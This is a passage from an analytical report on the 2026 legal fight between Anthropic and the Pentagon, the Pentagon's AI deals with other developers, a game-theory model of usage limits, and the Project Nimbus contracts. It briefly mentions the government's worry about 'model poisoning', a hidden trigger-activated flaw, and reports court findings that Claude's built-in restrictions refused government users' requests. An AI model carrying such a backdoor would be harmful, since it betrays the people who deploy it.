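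The government replied that the problem was the refusal, and that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. It pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without penalty. Lin responded that the government's own lawyers had told her Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever its contract said. If so, accepting the contract would not have removed the risk, which makes it harder to believe that the refusal created it. Anthropic's limits had also been in force for two years while the Pentagon cleared the company for secret work.

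Lin held that due process normally requires the government to give an American company notice and a chance to reply before labeling it a security risk and barring it from federal work. She found no emergency that justified skipping these steps. A reply might have changed the outcome, because Michael's memorandum relied on the mistaken claim that Anthropic could still control Claude after delivery. Anthropic can change Claude only by training a new model, and the Pentagon decides whether to install it.

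The government then changed its argument. On March 17, Michael said under oath that Anthropic's leaders might well shut off or alter Claude before or during an operation. A week later, he wrote only about the risk in new versions of Claude. The government's lawyers later called this risk "model poisoning". At a hearing on July 30, they argued that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the danger is hard to rule out, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

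That worry has some basis. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each version of Claude on the kinds of tasks they intend to give it, but those tests could miss a hidden flaw that appears only after a particular trigger. However, the government conceded that Claude is no riskier in this respect than any other company's model. The only difference was that officials no longer trusted Anthropic.

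### "Adversary" and the missing alternatives

Lin also held that the 2011 law did not cover Anthropic. In her view, "adversary", "sabotage" and "subvert" describe covert attacks, not a supplier openly insisting on a contract term. Michael had argued in his memorandum that Anthropic did meet the legal definition because its restrictive terms gave it an "operational veto".

The Pentagon had also skipped several steps. Hegseth wrote that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available, but Lin found no sign that anyone had considered them. Hegseth's six letters to congressional committees were identical and did not discuss any such measures. Pentagon rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Michael, who was still negotiating with Anthropic, wrote it instead, on the first business day after Hegseth had announced the result. Michael said that a reorganization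 had given his office this job, but the Pentagon had not changed the rule.

An obvious alternative was to stop buying Claude. The government objected that this would not keep Claude out of systems that other contractors build for the Pentagon. Lin replied that Michael never raised this concern in his memorandum, and that ordinary rules already restrict subcontracts with companies the government has barred. Her second point is weaker, because the rule she cites exempts off-the-shelf commercial products, which may include some versions of Claude. But the Pentagon could also have used its contracts with integrators such as Palantir to require a different model.

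Lin's order leaves the Pentagon free to end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means, and she wrote that it is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". She also rejected the company's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers and dismissed claims against agencies that had taken only temporary steps or none.

### Why the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion

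Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, focused on how Anthropic designs Claude. The company has blocked Claude entirely from some tasks, such as helping to make biological weapons, and trains it to follow a "constitution", a set of written principles about avoiding harm and respecting values such as privacy. Katsas noted that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. There had also been a dispute over whether Anthropic's contractual limits barred the use of Claude in a military operation abroad. In the D.C. Circuit's view, these facts gave the Pentagon "ample support" for doubting that Claude would work when needed.

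This is the government's best argument, because a commander has to know before an operation whether the software will carry out its task. A refusal halfway through could get people killed, even if the developer meant well. The government also doesn't need to show that Anthropic can access a classified network, because if training makes Claude refuse, the model already has that tendency when the Pentagon installs it.

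Whether the 2018 law covers this kind of risk depends mostly on the meaning of two verbs, "manipulate" and "deny." The majority used dictionary definitions, according to *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in the case. To "manipulate" a product means "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" it, and to "deny" its use means "to decline to grant or allow" that use. Neither definition requires a bad motive. On this reading, a developer that trains a model to refuse certain requests is manipulating the model's design to deny its use.

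The majority also rejected both constitutional claims. It held that the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and the reasons for it, then given the company a fair opportunity to contest it. On the speech claim, it held that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because the company favored more regulation of AI.

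Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the meaning of the 2018 law. She thought Congress was targeting "nefarious actors" who commit "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means", and that Anthropic was not one of them. (The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary wrongly reports that she thought Anthropic fit the definition.) She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk if it is willing and able to enforce limits on its product that the Pentagon finds unreasonable.

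Henderson's reading fits the wording better. If any deliberate control over a product counted as manipulation, Congress would not have needed to mention people who "maliciously introduce unwanted function", because introducing a function is already a way of controlling the product's design. The majority can answer that Congress used "maliciously" for only one item on the list, and that extracting data doesn't always require malice. The phrase "any person" gives the majority only limited support, because it extends the law to American companies and rogue employees without settling what conduct it covers. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, adds that the record of Congress's debates points to a narrower purpose than the dictionary does.

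### Where the two rulings conflict

The courts disagree partly because the statutes differ. Lin's finding that Anthropic is not an "adversary" has no bearing on a law that covers "any person", and the lack of an assessment by the under secretary for intelligence is relevant only under the rules for the 2011 law.

The two courts also considered different technical risks. Lin asked mainly whether Anthropic could sabotage a model, and Katsas asked whether the model might refuse a task because of its ordinary training. Claude might refuse an order even if Anthropic can't alter it after delivery. But the evidence for this risk of refusal is weaker than the majority's summary suggests. The refusal that Lin describes, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, involved the commercial version of Claude, so it is limited evidence about Claude Gov, the version for national security users.

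The two rulings do conflict on free speech. Both courts applied the First Amendment to a decision that Hegseth made on one day, and the government defended it with much the same facts in each case. Lin also judged the president's post and Hegseth's boycott order, whose insults make retaliation easier to prove, but she held that the formal designation was retaliation too.

The timing partly supports each side. Hegseth had threatened the designation two days before Amodei's public refusal, and Anthropic could have avoided it by accepting "all lawful uses", which fits Katsas's account of a dispute over a contract term. But Anthropic had already been arguing its case in the press for weeks, and Michael's memorandum lists Anthropic's publicity among the reasons for the designation. Officials were probably reacting to both the contract dispute and the publicity. If so, the government has to prove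 that it would have excluded Anthropic even without the publicity, which is hard given its own memorandum.

The courts also disagree about whether the Constitution required the Pentagon to give Anthropic a hearing before excluding it. Lin relied partly on the D.C. Circuit's own August 18 decision that the government should have heard from Hesai, a technology company, before labeling it a "Chinese military company". The 2018 law lets officials delay notice when national security is urgent, and the Pentagon used that exception against Anthropic. But a statute can't reduce what the Constitution requires, so the question is whether there was a real emergency. The Pentagon's case is stronger because the United States had just gone to war with Iran. But the Pentagon kept using Claude in that war, so it could surely have waited a week or two for Anthropic's reply.

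The two rulings are also in tension over less severe measures. Both laws require the same written finding about them. Lin considered that finding empty, but the D.C. Circuit upheld a decision that required it.

### The position in late 2026

On October 13, Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the panel's decision puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. That is a small sample for a forecast. The court had not announced a decision when Morse wrote on November 20, and none has come to light since.

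The government appealed Lin's March order to a different appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, which put the appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled. It's unclear whether the government has also appealed Lin's final judgment. If the Ninth Circuit hears such an appeal and agrees with her, the Supreme Court would have a reason to settle the disagreement about speech.

The exclusion under the 2018 law remains in force because no court has suspended it. The Pentagon can refuse to buy from Anthropic and stop other contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. Lin's judgment protects the rest of the company's business, so civilian agencies don't have to follow the president's order to drop Claude, and defense contractors can use Claude in work for other customers.

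That line is hard to follow in practice because a contractor may use Claude to write code for a commercial product and later sell the product to the Pentagon. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, by lawyers at Blank Rome, recommends that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. A cautious company may therefore stop using them even for work where Hegseth had no authority to forbid them.

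### What a supplier now risks by refusing

The rulings matter to other companies because they change what a supplier risks by rejecting a Pentagon term. It used to risk losing the contract, and now it also risks losing its work as a subcontractor and acquiring a label that worries its other customers.

Trade groups think the exclusion of Anthropic threatens the whole industry. Industry Trade Associations (2026) told Lin that the measures had already led companies to end contracts and freeze partnerships, and that their members feared similar treatment without findings or process. After the September ruling, CCIA warned that the 2018 law could become a way to coerce suppliers, because officials can now treat an openly stated license term as a security risk.

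Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that favors the administration, sided with the Pentagon. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he accepted that courts should review national security claims and that a company may "criticize the government and decline its business". But he argued that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty the Pentagon faces when a critical AI supplier reserves control over lawful military uses.

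Thayer's principle is a good reason for the Pentagon to refuse such terms. It is a weaker reason to exclude Anthropic, because the company had offered to help the Pentagon change suppliers, which is close to what Thayer says a company may do.

The trade groups' fear is too broad in one respect. A company that argues about price or delivery dates is not manipulating a product, and the 2018 law covers only information technology. Officials must also find in writing that an exclusion is necessary. But that requirement protects suppliers only if judges examine the finding closely, and the D.C. Circuit deferred heavily to the Pentagon.

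The majority's reading most exposes AI developers, including those that reached agreements with the Pentagon. The filters that OpenAI says it runs on military requests are a much clearer way to "deny" the use of a model than anything in Claude Gov. Under that reading, they could qualify as a supply-chain risk if they blocked something the Pentagon wanted. The Pentagon has no reason to make that claim while it is on good terms with OpenAI, but OpenAI's negotiators will know that it could.

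Lin's ruling gives a company some protection for criticizing the Pentagon in public, but neither ruling gives it a right to keep the Pentagon's business while rejecting the Pentagon's terms. A developer that wants usage limits could therefore list in the contract which requests its model will refuse, and let the Pentagon test those refusals before installing the model. That would answer Katsas's concern about uncertainty, though under his definition of "deny", even a refusal the Pentagon knew about in advance might count against the company later.

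## May to December 2026: competition after Anthropic's exclusion

On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use". Anthropic was not among them, although Claude had been the only frontier model on those networks as late as February. By early October, the Pentagon had reportedly stopped using Claude. Anthropic's rivals took over the work on looser terms than Anthropic had wanted. Google's terms are reportedly looser than those OpenAI accepted two months earlier.

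### Eight agreements, three frontier developers

Some reports count seven companies. The Pentagon's statement that morning, reproduced in MLex's *US DoD announces agreements with frontier AI companies for classified work* (2026), lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Oracle joined a few hours later, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026), and the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* now lists all eight. SpaceX is on the list because it now includes xAI.

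A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies in the eight agreements already had contracts and others were still settling the details. The Pentagon did not announce what it would pay or when the models would be available.

Only OpenAI, Google and SpaceX supplied frontier models that the Pentagon had been buying since 2025. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, described Microsoft and Amazon as infrastructure companies. Reflection, a startup backed by Nvidia, had not publicly released any model by July, when Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Hegseth to ask why the Pentagon had chosen it (Warren (2026)). The Pentagon therefore went from one frontier developer on its classified networks to three, plus companies that supplied computing power or might supply models later.

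Michael said the Pentagon had learned that it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". In September, he asked what would have happened if the Pentagon's only model had come from a developer that fell behind. That risk would be a good reason to want several suppliers even if Anthropic had never objected to anything. Warren suspected a second motive, citing a *New York Times* report that officials hoped the new deals would push Anthropic to accept "any lawful use". Both motives are plausible, since a buyer with several suppliers is safer and can insist on its own terms.

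### What xAI and Google accepted

xAI seems to have accepted the Pentagon's terms first. In February, a senior official told Axios that one developer was "ok with 'all lawful use' at any classification level", and another source identified it as xAI, which did not comment.

Google signed its agreement with the Pentagon in the last week of April. A source confirmed to Axios that it allows "all lawful use" (*Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*, 2026). Most of the other details come from the technology news site The Information, as relayed by Tom's Hardware. The contract includes a statement that the Pentagon should not use the AI for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". It gives Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions and requires Google to help change its safety settings and filters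 when the government asks.

| | xAI | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic permission | "All lawful use" | "All lawful purposes" | "Any lawful government purpose" |
| Autonomous weapons | No limit reported | A ban where law or policy already requires human control | Should not be used without "appropriate" human oversight |
| Surveillance of Americans | No limit reported | A ban on intentional domestic surveillance | Mass surveillance should not happen, perhaps on the same condition |
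| Filters | Not public | OpenAI says it has full discretion | Google adjusts them at the government's request |
| Basis for this | Unnamed sources | Published extracts and company statements | Unnamed sources |

Google's sentence on weapons is in one way broader than OpenAI's, because it doesn't depend on some other rule requiring human control. But "should not" is weaker than "will not", and the Pentagon would presumably decide what oversight is appropriate. It's also unclear whether the oversight condition applies to surveillance. If it does, the contract allows mass surveillance of Americans as long as someone supervises it properly. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote that his employer was relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

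The bigger difference between OpenAI's and Google's deals is who controls the filters. OpenAI's best protection was its claim to control its own safeguards, and Google reportedly gave up that control. The evidence for this is thin. The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* points out that Google has never confirmed the deal's terms and that the phrase "any lawful government purpose" comes from a single anonymous source. Axios also had a source, who could be the same person.

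Tom's Hardware reports that Google left the Pentagon's $100 million drone-swarm program around the time it signed its contract. An "any lawful use" clause governs how a customer uses a product it has bought, so a company that accepts one can still decline to bid for other projects.

Even less is known about the other companies. Fortune lists Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon among those that agreed to terms similar to OpenAI's and xAI's. Warren asked Hegseth whether all eight contracts were identical, and whether any company had received narrower language that the Pentagon had refused Anthropic. She asked for answers by July 20, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published any.

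### A game with two companies

A simple game shows why it matters whether the terms are equal. The figures are illustrative, in millions of dollars, and nobody has measured the real ones.

Two developers have the same usage limit. The Pentagon offers a contract worth 200 and wants the limit removed. Each developer can hold to the limit or yield, and neither can bind the other to a choice. Yielding reduces a developer's payoff by 50, because staff leave, customers object, and its leaders may value the limit itself. If both yield, they split the contract and each nets 50 (100 minus 50). If only one yields, it takes the whole contract and nets 150, while the other loses 20 because the government excludes it. If both hold to the limit, the Pentagon has to buy on their terms or do without, and each developer expects 80.

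| | The rival holds | The rival yields |
|---|---|---|
| You hold | You get 80 | You lose 20 |
| You yield | You get 150 | You get 50 |

Yielding leaves a developer 70 better off whatever its rival does. In this prisoner's dilemma, both developers therefore yield and get 50 each, although they would get 80 each if both held.

The dilemma arises only when a developer's loss from dropping the limit, c, is between 20 and 120. If the rival holds, a developer does better by yielding when 200 − c is more than 80. If the rival yields, it does better by yielding when 100 − c is more than −20. Both conditions require c to be below 120. Above 120, each developer does better by holding whatever its rival does, so the limit survives without any agreement. Below 20, the developers would rather yield together than hold together, so they have no shared interest in the limit.

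It also depends on the Pentagon's freedom to sign with one developer on terms the other has refused. If the Pentagon had to offer both the same terms and buy from both, either both would get 80 or both would get 50, so both would prefer to hold.

The limit can disappear gradually. After OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes", its control over filters was one of the few restrictions left. If the reports about Google are right, Google has given up this control while OpenAI still has it, and the Pentagon can ask OpenAI for the same concession when their agreement next comes up for amendment.

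The game leaves out much of the actual situation. There were more than two developers, and xAI apparently put little value on the limit, so by late February there may have been no chance that every developer would keep it. Anthropic still kept the limit, and its leaders may have put the loss from yielding above the threshold or expected the courts to cancel the penalty.

The payoffs also measure what is good for the companies, which isn't necessarily good for the public. If a limit wasn't worth having, the public loses nothing when companies abandon it. Governments hold competitions so that suppliers will outbid each other, and to the Pentagon, suppliers that all keep the same limit look much like a cartel refusing to sell what the customer needs.

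### Why OpenAI asked for equal terms

When Altman announced OpenAI's deal, he wrote that the company was asking the Pentagon "to offer these same terms to all AI companies", and that everyone should be willing to accept them (Fortune (2026)). This request is odd in the game, because OpenAI had gained 150 by yielding while Anthropic held, and its share would have fallen to 50 if Anthropic had accepted the same terms.

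Altman may have meant what he said. thezvi believes OpenAI signed to calm the dispute. A company that expects to supply the Pentagon for years also has reason to dislike a precedent of the Pentagon trying to ruin a supplier.

Equal terms also have commercial advantages that the simple game omits. The first developer to yield attracts all the anger, but if every developer has signed, an engineer who objects has few competitors to move to. Suppose the loss from yielding falls from 50 to 10 when both developers yield. Each then ends up with 90, more than the 80 each gets if both hold out. Google benefited from this in April when, as Fortune pointed out, it could tell its staff that it was hardly the only company to accept such terms. It didn't have that argument in 2018.

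A uniform contract would also have stopped rivals from undercutting OpenAI. If every developer had kept full discretion over its filters, Google could not have won favor by giving up that discretion. The reported difference between the OpenAI and Google contracts suggests that the Pentagon did not grant Altman's request, or that it treated OpenAI's terms as the most a company could get.

### What the threat of exclusion changes

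Without a penalty, a developer that held alone would get nothing, instead of losing 20. Against a rival that yields, it would do better to hold if its loss from dropping the limit exceeded 100. The penalty of 20 raises that threshold to 120. A small penalty therefore changes the decision only of a developer that was already close to indifferent between holding and yielding.

A severe penalty can make a developer's choice depend on what it expects its rival to do. Suppose exclusion brings a loss of 100 because it drives away civilian customers, and a developer values its limit at 150, well above the original threshold. If its rival holds, it prefers to hold (80 against 50). If its rival yields, holding loses 100 and yielding loses 50, so it yields. One defection can therefore lead both to abandon a limit they wanted to keep. Hegseth's order of February 27, which barred every military contractor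 from any business with Anthropic, threatened a penalty of this kind. The exclusion that the D.C. Circuit upheld in September is narrower but still adds to the penalty for refusing.

Nobody outside the companies knows how much this influenced the developers that signed after February. The order of events fits deterrence, since Google agreed while the exclusion was in force, and Fortune mentions an argument that refusing could bring significant legal and business risks. But Google had dropped its ban on weapons work a year before, and was already negotiating over classified use when the Pentagon threatened Anthropic. In the game, a developer that loses little enough by yielding would also have yielded without a penalty.

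### Could the companies have compared notes?

Parties usually escape a prisoner's dilemma by reaching an agreement. According to thezvi, who relied partly on private sources, OpenAI felt that antitrust law prevented it from consulting Anthropic about terms, and the two companies never discussed them.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harms. They treat a few kinds as illegal "per se", without considering the reasons for them. Published legal analysis of cooperation between AI developers has mostly not dealt with military terms, but much of it applies to them too.

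Comparing drafts is the lesser risk, but the Justice Department has argued that sharing information can violate Section 1 even without proof of an agreement to fix prices, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026). Two companies that swapped contract language while negotiating with the same customer in the same week would be taking a legal risk, and most lawyers would have advised OpenAI against it. A court still might not have found a violation, because the language concerned uses of the product and not its price.

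An agreement to refuse together is much riskier. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) examines a joint pause in AI development, which a court could treat as an agreement to restrict output and rule illegal per se. A shared usage limit is milder because the developers would withhold only certain uses and still sell as much as they could, but a court might see it as a boycott of one customer. ProMarket raises a similar concern about Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic and about 40 other companies share information on software security, because a joint decision to exclude others may count as a "concerted refusal to deal".

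The developers also could not count on a safety defense. Felstead cites *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, in which an association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous engineering. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead accepts that courts might be more sympathetic about catastrophic risks from AI, which fall mostly on people who are not parties to any deal.

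The closest precedent may be *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990). Private lawyers whom Washington, D.C., paid to defend poor clients agreed to take no new cases until the city raised their fees. They argued that better pay would mean better defense, but the Supreme Court held the boycott illegal per se. AI developers could reply that they weren't asking for money. The Court had protected a civil rights boycott in *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), and it later explained that those boycotters had sought no special advantage. Companies competing for a defense contract would find it harder to show that they sought none.

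OpenAI's caution was therefore reasonable, but it probably made little difference. In the basic game, yielding is the better choice whatever the rival does, so knowing the rival's plans wouldn't change a developer's decision. Only a binding promise would help, and the law is most likely to condemn that kind of agreement. Felstead notes the same problem with a pause, since the features that would make it work, such as commitment and verification, are also evidence of an illegal agreement. Knowing the rival's plans would matter more under a severe penalty, because each developer's best choice would then depend on the other's.

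Developers might also keep a limit without an agreement. Suppose the two face the same choice every year, and each expects that if either yields once, both will yield from then on. Holding is worth 80 a year, while yielding is worth 150 once and 50 a year afterward. Holding pays if a dollar next year is worth at least 70 cents to them now. Companies that decide separately to keep a limit do not break Section 1, which applies only to agreements. But this works only if each can see whether the other has yielded, and the Pentagon keeps most of the contracts secret.

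Few companies would want to test this in court. The risks Felstead mentions include triple damages, class actions, and state attorneys general, who would not be bound by federal promises of leniency. Federal agencies withdrew their guidance on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and opened an inquiry into new guidance in February 2026, according to *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities for Competitor Collaborations* (2026), from the law firm Wiley. The International Center for Law & Economics quotes Anthropic as saying that clearer rules would help developers decide whether they can work together on safety standards.

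Legislation would solve the problem, because a company that obeys a statute isn't conspiring with its competitors. Terms set by the customer would also solve it, which may be another reason Altman took his request to the Pentagon. If the Pentagon published its contracts, every developer could read its rivals' terms without contacting them.

### Staff and customers push the other way

Pressure on AI developers to keep their limits on military use comes largely from employees and customers. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026) describes two efforts by employees to increase that pressure in February. Unions and campaign groups representing workers at Google, Amazon and Microsoft urged those companies to refuse the Pentagon's demands. Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter asking their executives to put aside their differences and "stand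 together", though an antitrust lawyer would have advised the executives against doing so.

All four companies were on the Pentagon's list by May 1. Google told its staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the military, despite another staff letter against the classified deal. So employee pressure was not enough to prevent any of these deals.

Scientific American attributes the surveillance limits that OpenAI added in March to massive pressure from inside and outside the company. That pressure changed the contract's wording but did not make Altman give up the contract. The timing also helped, because the Pentagon had just lost Anthropic as a supplier and would not have wanted a public quarrel with OpenAI too.

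Anthropic found some support in military circles. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who had directed Project Maven, wrote that no large language model in its current form should be considered for a fully lethal autonomous weapon. Nicole Van Rooijen, the director of the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, was less impressed and called Anthropic's limits "a bare minimum of responsible conduct".

In the days after Hegseth's announcement, Capital Brief reported that some users were boycotting ChatGPT while defense technology companies were dropping Claude. The contractors' decision is weak evidence of what they thought of usage limits, because they had to worry about keeping their own Pentagon business. Stone (2026) reported in *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* that defense startups were suddenly hearing from generals, combatant commands and wealthy investors.

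Anthropic's total revenue is a poor guide to whether it lost more business from contractors than it gained from sympathetic users. The Pentagon had committed very little money to its 2025 agreement with the company, and by Amodei's account the formal designation left most customers unaffected. Sales to businesses that had never thought about military AI could easily hide either change. Opinion polls are also a poor guide, because people may approve of a company's stand without switching chatbots. A better test would compare customers that hold defense contracts with similar ones that don't, before and after February 27. If only the contractors left, the exclusion was the cause. If sympathy brought in users, individual subscriptions would grow faster than they had before.

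### Replacing Claude

The Pentagon missed its deadline of about September 1 for removing Anthropic's products. Michael told reporters on September 10 that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Work on Maven Smart System had moved "months ago".

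The BBC reported on October 5 that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude. A Korean summary of that report, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), says the number of systems that contained Claude delayed its removal by about two months, though the summary's own dates imply closer to five weeks.

In February, a senior official expected that replacing Claude would be massively disruptive. The replacement took seven months, partly during a war, and Michael said it had "been great". He is not a neutral judge, and the Pentagon has not published figures on errors or lost time. But if the change went even moderately well, it weakens the claim that Anthropic's limits amounted to a veto, because the Pentagon could switch to other developers. It also suggests that a developer with the only suitable product keeps its bargaining power for months rather than years.

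Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than both. The Pentagon had probably stopped installing new versions of Claude after the dispute, and if so, this is not a fair comparison of the developers. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription at home could replace four hours of work on government systems. This official blamed the systems because GenAI.mil did not let users build agents or connect the AI to their email, limits that a better model would not remove.

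### What the Pentagon was doing anyway

Several of these changes would probably have happened without the dispute. The Pentagon signed prototype agreements with all four frontier developers in 2025, and the prototypes became the basis of the tools now on its classified networks, according to The Intercept (2026). xAI's classified deal came four days before the order to stop using Claude, and OpenAI and Google were already in talks. Axios reported that all three had lifted their ordinary safeguards for unclassified work by mid-February. Grok and ChatGPT did not join Gemini on GenAI.mil until August 31, a step that *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) calls long-anticipated.

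Hegseth had ordered in January, before Anthropic's exclusion, that every AI contract include the language "any lawful use." OpenAI, Google and xAI would therefore have faced that demand even if Anthropic had accepted it.

The clearest effect of the dispute was Claude's departure from the classified networks, where it would otherwise probably have stayed as one of four models. The dispute also made the other deals more urgent, which may have helped OpenAI get its surveillance language so quickly, and it showed every later bidder what could happen to a company that refused. It probably also prompted the sudden interest in small suppliers, since Stone's startups had been available to the generals all along.

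### The agencies that still want Anthropic

Parts of the government still wanted Anthropic's models. Breaking Defense noted in May that the National Security Agency was reportedly using Mythos, a new Anthropic model with significant cyber warfare abilities that the company had not yet released to the public. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, and because Mythos was new, the agency was not simply using an old system until it could be replaced.

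Even if the report is right, it doesn't show that the NSA accepted the two limits Anthropic had fought over. Neither limit covers hacking foreign networks or finding flaws in software, and Anthropic's policy for military customers allowed offensive cyber operations by January. So the two sides could work together on cyber operations without settling their argument about surveillance and weapons. The terms of this use are not public.

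Administration officials also disagreed publicly about Anthropic. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on September 2 that "We trust Anthropic" and that the company was "back on the right side". Michael replied the next day that it was still a supply-chain risk for the Pentagon and the defense industry (Curi, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, 2026). Curi adds that personality differences had worsened the dispute and that Anthropic had given co-founder Tom Brown a larger role in its dealings with the White House. Relations with the White House could therefore improve without any change in the contract terms, but the D.C. Circuit's decision three weeks later left Michael's position in force (Federal Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

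Mythos also suggests that a developer could keep a limit its rivals have dropped if its model can do something no other model can. In the game, the developer that holds alone loses 20 because the Pentagon can buy the same thing elsewhere. Some agencies will keep buying a model that has no substitute. If this turns the loss of 20 into a gain of 60, holding beats yielding (60 against 50) even after the rival has yielded. The advantage lasts only until a rival builds something comparable, and Claude's position on the classified networks lasted less than a year after the Pentagon first demanded "all lawful uses".

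## 2021 to 2026: contracts in Israel, China and Europe

Israel obtained terms much like "any lawful use" from Google and Amazon in 2021, almost five years before the Pentagon demanded them from every AI supplier. The Chinese military often does not need to negotiate such terms, because it can download leading Chinese models for free. European governments have signed agreements with AI developers but have published little about what those agreements allow either side to do.

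### Project Nimbus

Project Nimbus is a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing and AI services to the Israeli government, including its military. It runs for an initial seven years. The Israeli officials who drafted it worried that a foreign court, or pressure from employees and shareholders, might lead the companies to stop serving Israel.

The Wire's *No restrictions and a secret wink*, a republished investigation by +972 Magazine, Local Call and The Guardian, describes how they guarded against this. According to leaked Finance Ministry documents, the contract bars both companies from restricting Israel's use of their services, even if that use violates their terms of service or the companies later change their policies. A company that restricted use would face a lawsuit and heavy financial penalties. Breese (2026) notes in *The Google Whistleblower Taking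 on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* that the companies also can't deny service to particular government bodies. Google could not, for example, keep serving the health ministry while refusing the army.

Israel may use any service in the companies' catalogs as long as it does not break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the technology. This amounts to an "any lawful use" clause with Israeli law as the standard.

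Google has described the deal differently, with a spokesperson telling reporters in 2024 that the ministries using Nimbus "agree to comply with our Terms of Service and Acceptable Use Policy". But The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google’s Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024) quotes an Israeli government overview of the contract, according to which the only terms that apply are the "Adjusted Terms of Service". These adjusted terms are confidential. Google's statement could be literally true if it referred to them, but the spokesperson linked to the public versions.

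In December 2020, before Google won the contract, one of its lawyers warned executives that the contract would be non-negotiable, that Israel could change it unilaterally, and that Google would have "almost no ability to sue" for damages if Israel broke the rules on permitted uses. Google also acknowledged in a confidential internal report, described in The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025), that it could not fully monitor or prevent what Israel did with the technology.

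Israel had a good reason to want such terms. A government that keeps its records on foreign companies' servers depends on those companies for ordinary administration as well as for war, and a sudden cut-off could harm people unconnected to the army. The White House memorandum of June 2026 serves a similar purpose for AI that the American military relies on. But Nimbus reportedly protects every use, including those that the companies' public policies prohibit.

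Under a second reported clause, if a foreign court orders Google or Amazon to hand over Israeli data without telling Israel, the company must send Israel a payment whose amount encodes the telephone code of the court's country. A payment of 1,000 shekels means the United States (+1), and 3,900 means Italy (+39). If identifying the country would reveal too much, the company pays 100,000 shekels to signal only that someone has obtained Israel's data. Both companies deny evading their legal obligations, and neither answered when asked whether it had ever used the code. Israel's Finance Ministry said the suggestion that it compels companies to break the law is baseless.

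### Microsoft cuts off an intelligence unit

Microsoft worked with the Israeli military under separate contracts. On August 6, 2025, The Guardian reported that Unit 8200, the military's electronic eavesdropping unit, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud platform to store recordings of phone calls collected through mass surveillance of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. In May, Microsoft had said that a review had found no evidence of its technology being used to harm people in Gaza.

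Microsoft opened a new review and, on September 25, disabled some of the unit's subscriptions, including cloud storage and AI services. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in a message, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, that the company did this because its standard terms prohibit the mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft kept its other work for Israel, including cybersecurity. Associated Press' *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products* (2025) notes that AP reporters had also revealed Israeli military use of Azure earlier that year.

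Microsoft found the breach by reviewing its own financial records, internal documents and messages, because its privacy commitments prevented it from reading the customer's files. The reviewers found that the ministry was using Azure storage in the Netherlands along with AI services. That supported parts of The Guardian's account, but Microsoft could tell from such records only how much storage a customer used, not what it kept there. Smith thanked the newspaper because its sources had information that Microsoft could not get. Without the leak, the company would probably not have enforced its policy.

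The Guardian reported that the recordings had already left the Netherlands in early August, within days of its first article, and that the unit planned to transfer them to Amazon. If the reports about Nimbus are right, Amazon could hardly have objected. Google and Amazon reportedly won Nimbus over Microsoft partly because they were willing to accept Israel's conditions.

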